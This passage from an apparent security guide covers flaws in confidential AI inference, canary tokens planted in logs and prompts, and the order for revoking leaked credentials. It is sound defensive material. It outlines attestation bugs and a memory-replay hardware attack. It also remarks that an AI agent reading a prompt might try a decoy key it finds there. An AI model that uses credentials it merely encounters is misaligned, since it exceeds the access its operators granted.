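Attestation is also hard to implement. Trail of Bits audited a similar system at WhatsApp before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). For example, the server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the fingerprint, so an insider could have added malicious code without changing the certificate. The certificate also didn't include a fresh random number from the user's device, so an attacker who broke in once could have reused an old certificate indefinitely. Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits regards the problems as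 implementation mistakes and thinks the approach itself can work.

The hardware can also be attacked. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that uses a device attached to the server's memory to replay old encrypted data. The attacker needs control of the server and physical access. That rules out nearly all outside hackers, but not a dishonest provider, which is one of the threats this hardware is supposed to protect against.

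Confidential inference is still worth having for sensitive prompts because it makes casual reading and routine storage by the provider much harder. A buyer should check the certificate in its own software and ask which systems outside the protected machine can change what runs inside it. The documents behind a prompt need protecting as well. Yaluhin (2026) notes in *SoK*, a survey of ways to keep prompts and documents confidential, that earlier surveys left out retrieval, the step in which the contract assistant fetches its clauses. A protected model server doesn't keep those clauses confidential if they come from an open vector store.

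### Planting canary tokens

A company can copy the Dragos method on a small scale by putting canary tokens in its own logs and in some of the prompts it sends out. Each log and each provider should get a different token, so that an alert shows where the thief found the token. As in that experiment, a working cloud key for an empty account gives clearer evidence of theft than a link.

The company's redaction filter would probably mask a decoy key planted in the logs, so an administrator has to exempt the key or add it after redaction. Test prompts containing the key should go to a model without tools, since an agent might try the key and set off the alarm.

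One token is enough if a thief copies the whole log and tries every key in it. If the thief takes a random 5% of the records, the chance of taking at least one token is 5% when the log contains one token and 95% when it contains 60.

Dragos advises treating any use of a token as an incident. Attackers tested some of its keys within hours, so the alert has to reach someone who can act at night. That person also needs a list of the real credentials that might have leaked with the token.

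### What to revoke first

The thieves in the Dragos experiment looked for further secrets and tried to create new keys and users, as The Hacker News reported, which is a guide to what is urgent. A company can put its leaked credentials in a similar order of danger:

1. Keys that can create users or other keys, including cloud administrator keys and the AI gateway's master key.
2. Keys that open a store of further secrets.
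3. Model provider keys, which can run up a large bill within a day.
4. Passwords and access tokens for customer data, and private links to shared files.
5. Everything else that appeared in the leaked text.

If two teams are available, they should work on the first three groups at the same time. A password to a database of millions of medical records would also move to the top of the list.

Replacing the original key isn't enough if the thief has already created another one. The team should look for users, keys and scheduled tasks that appeared after the leak began, and end any open sessions, because a session can stay active after the password is changed. NEAR AI revoked all active sessions and administrator credentials when it detected an intruder, and replaced the remaining credentials afterwards.

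Some of the secrets will belong to other people, such as a customer who pasted a password into a support chat. The company can't revoke those, so it has to contact their owners, and should do so while it is still replacing its own keys.
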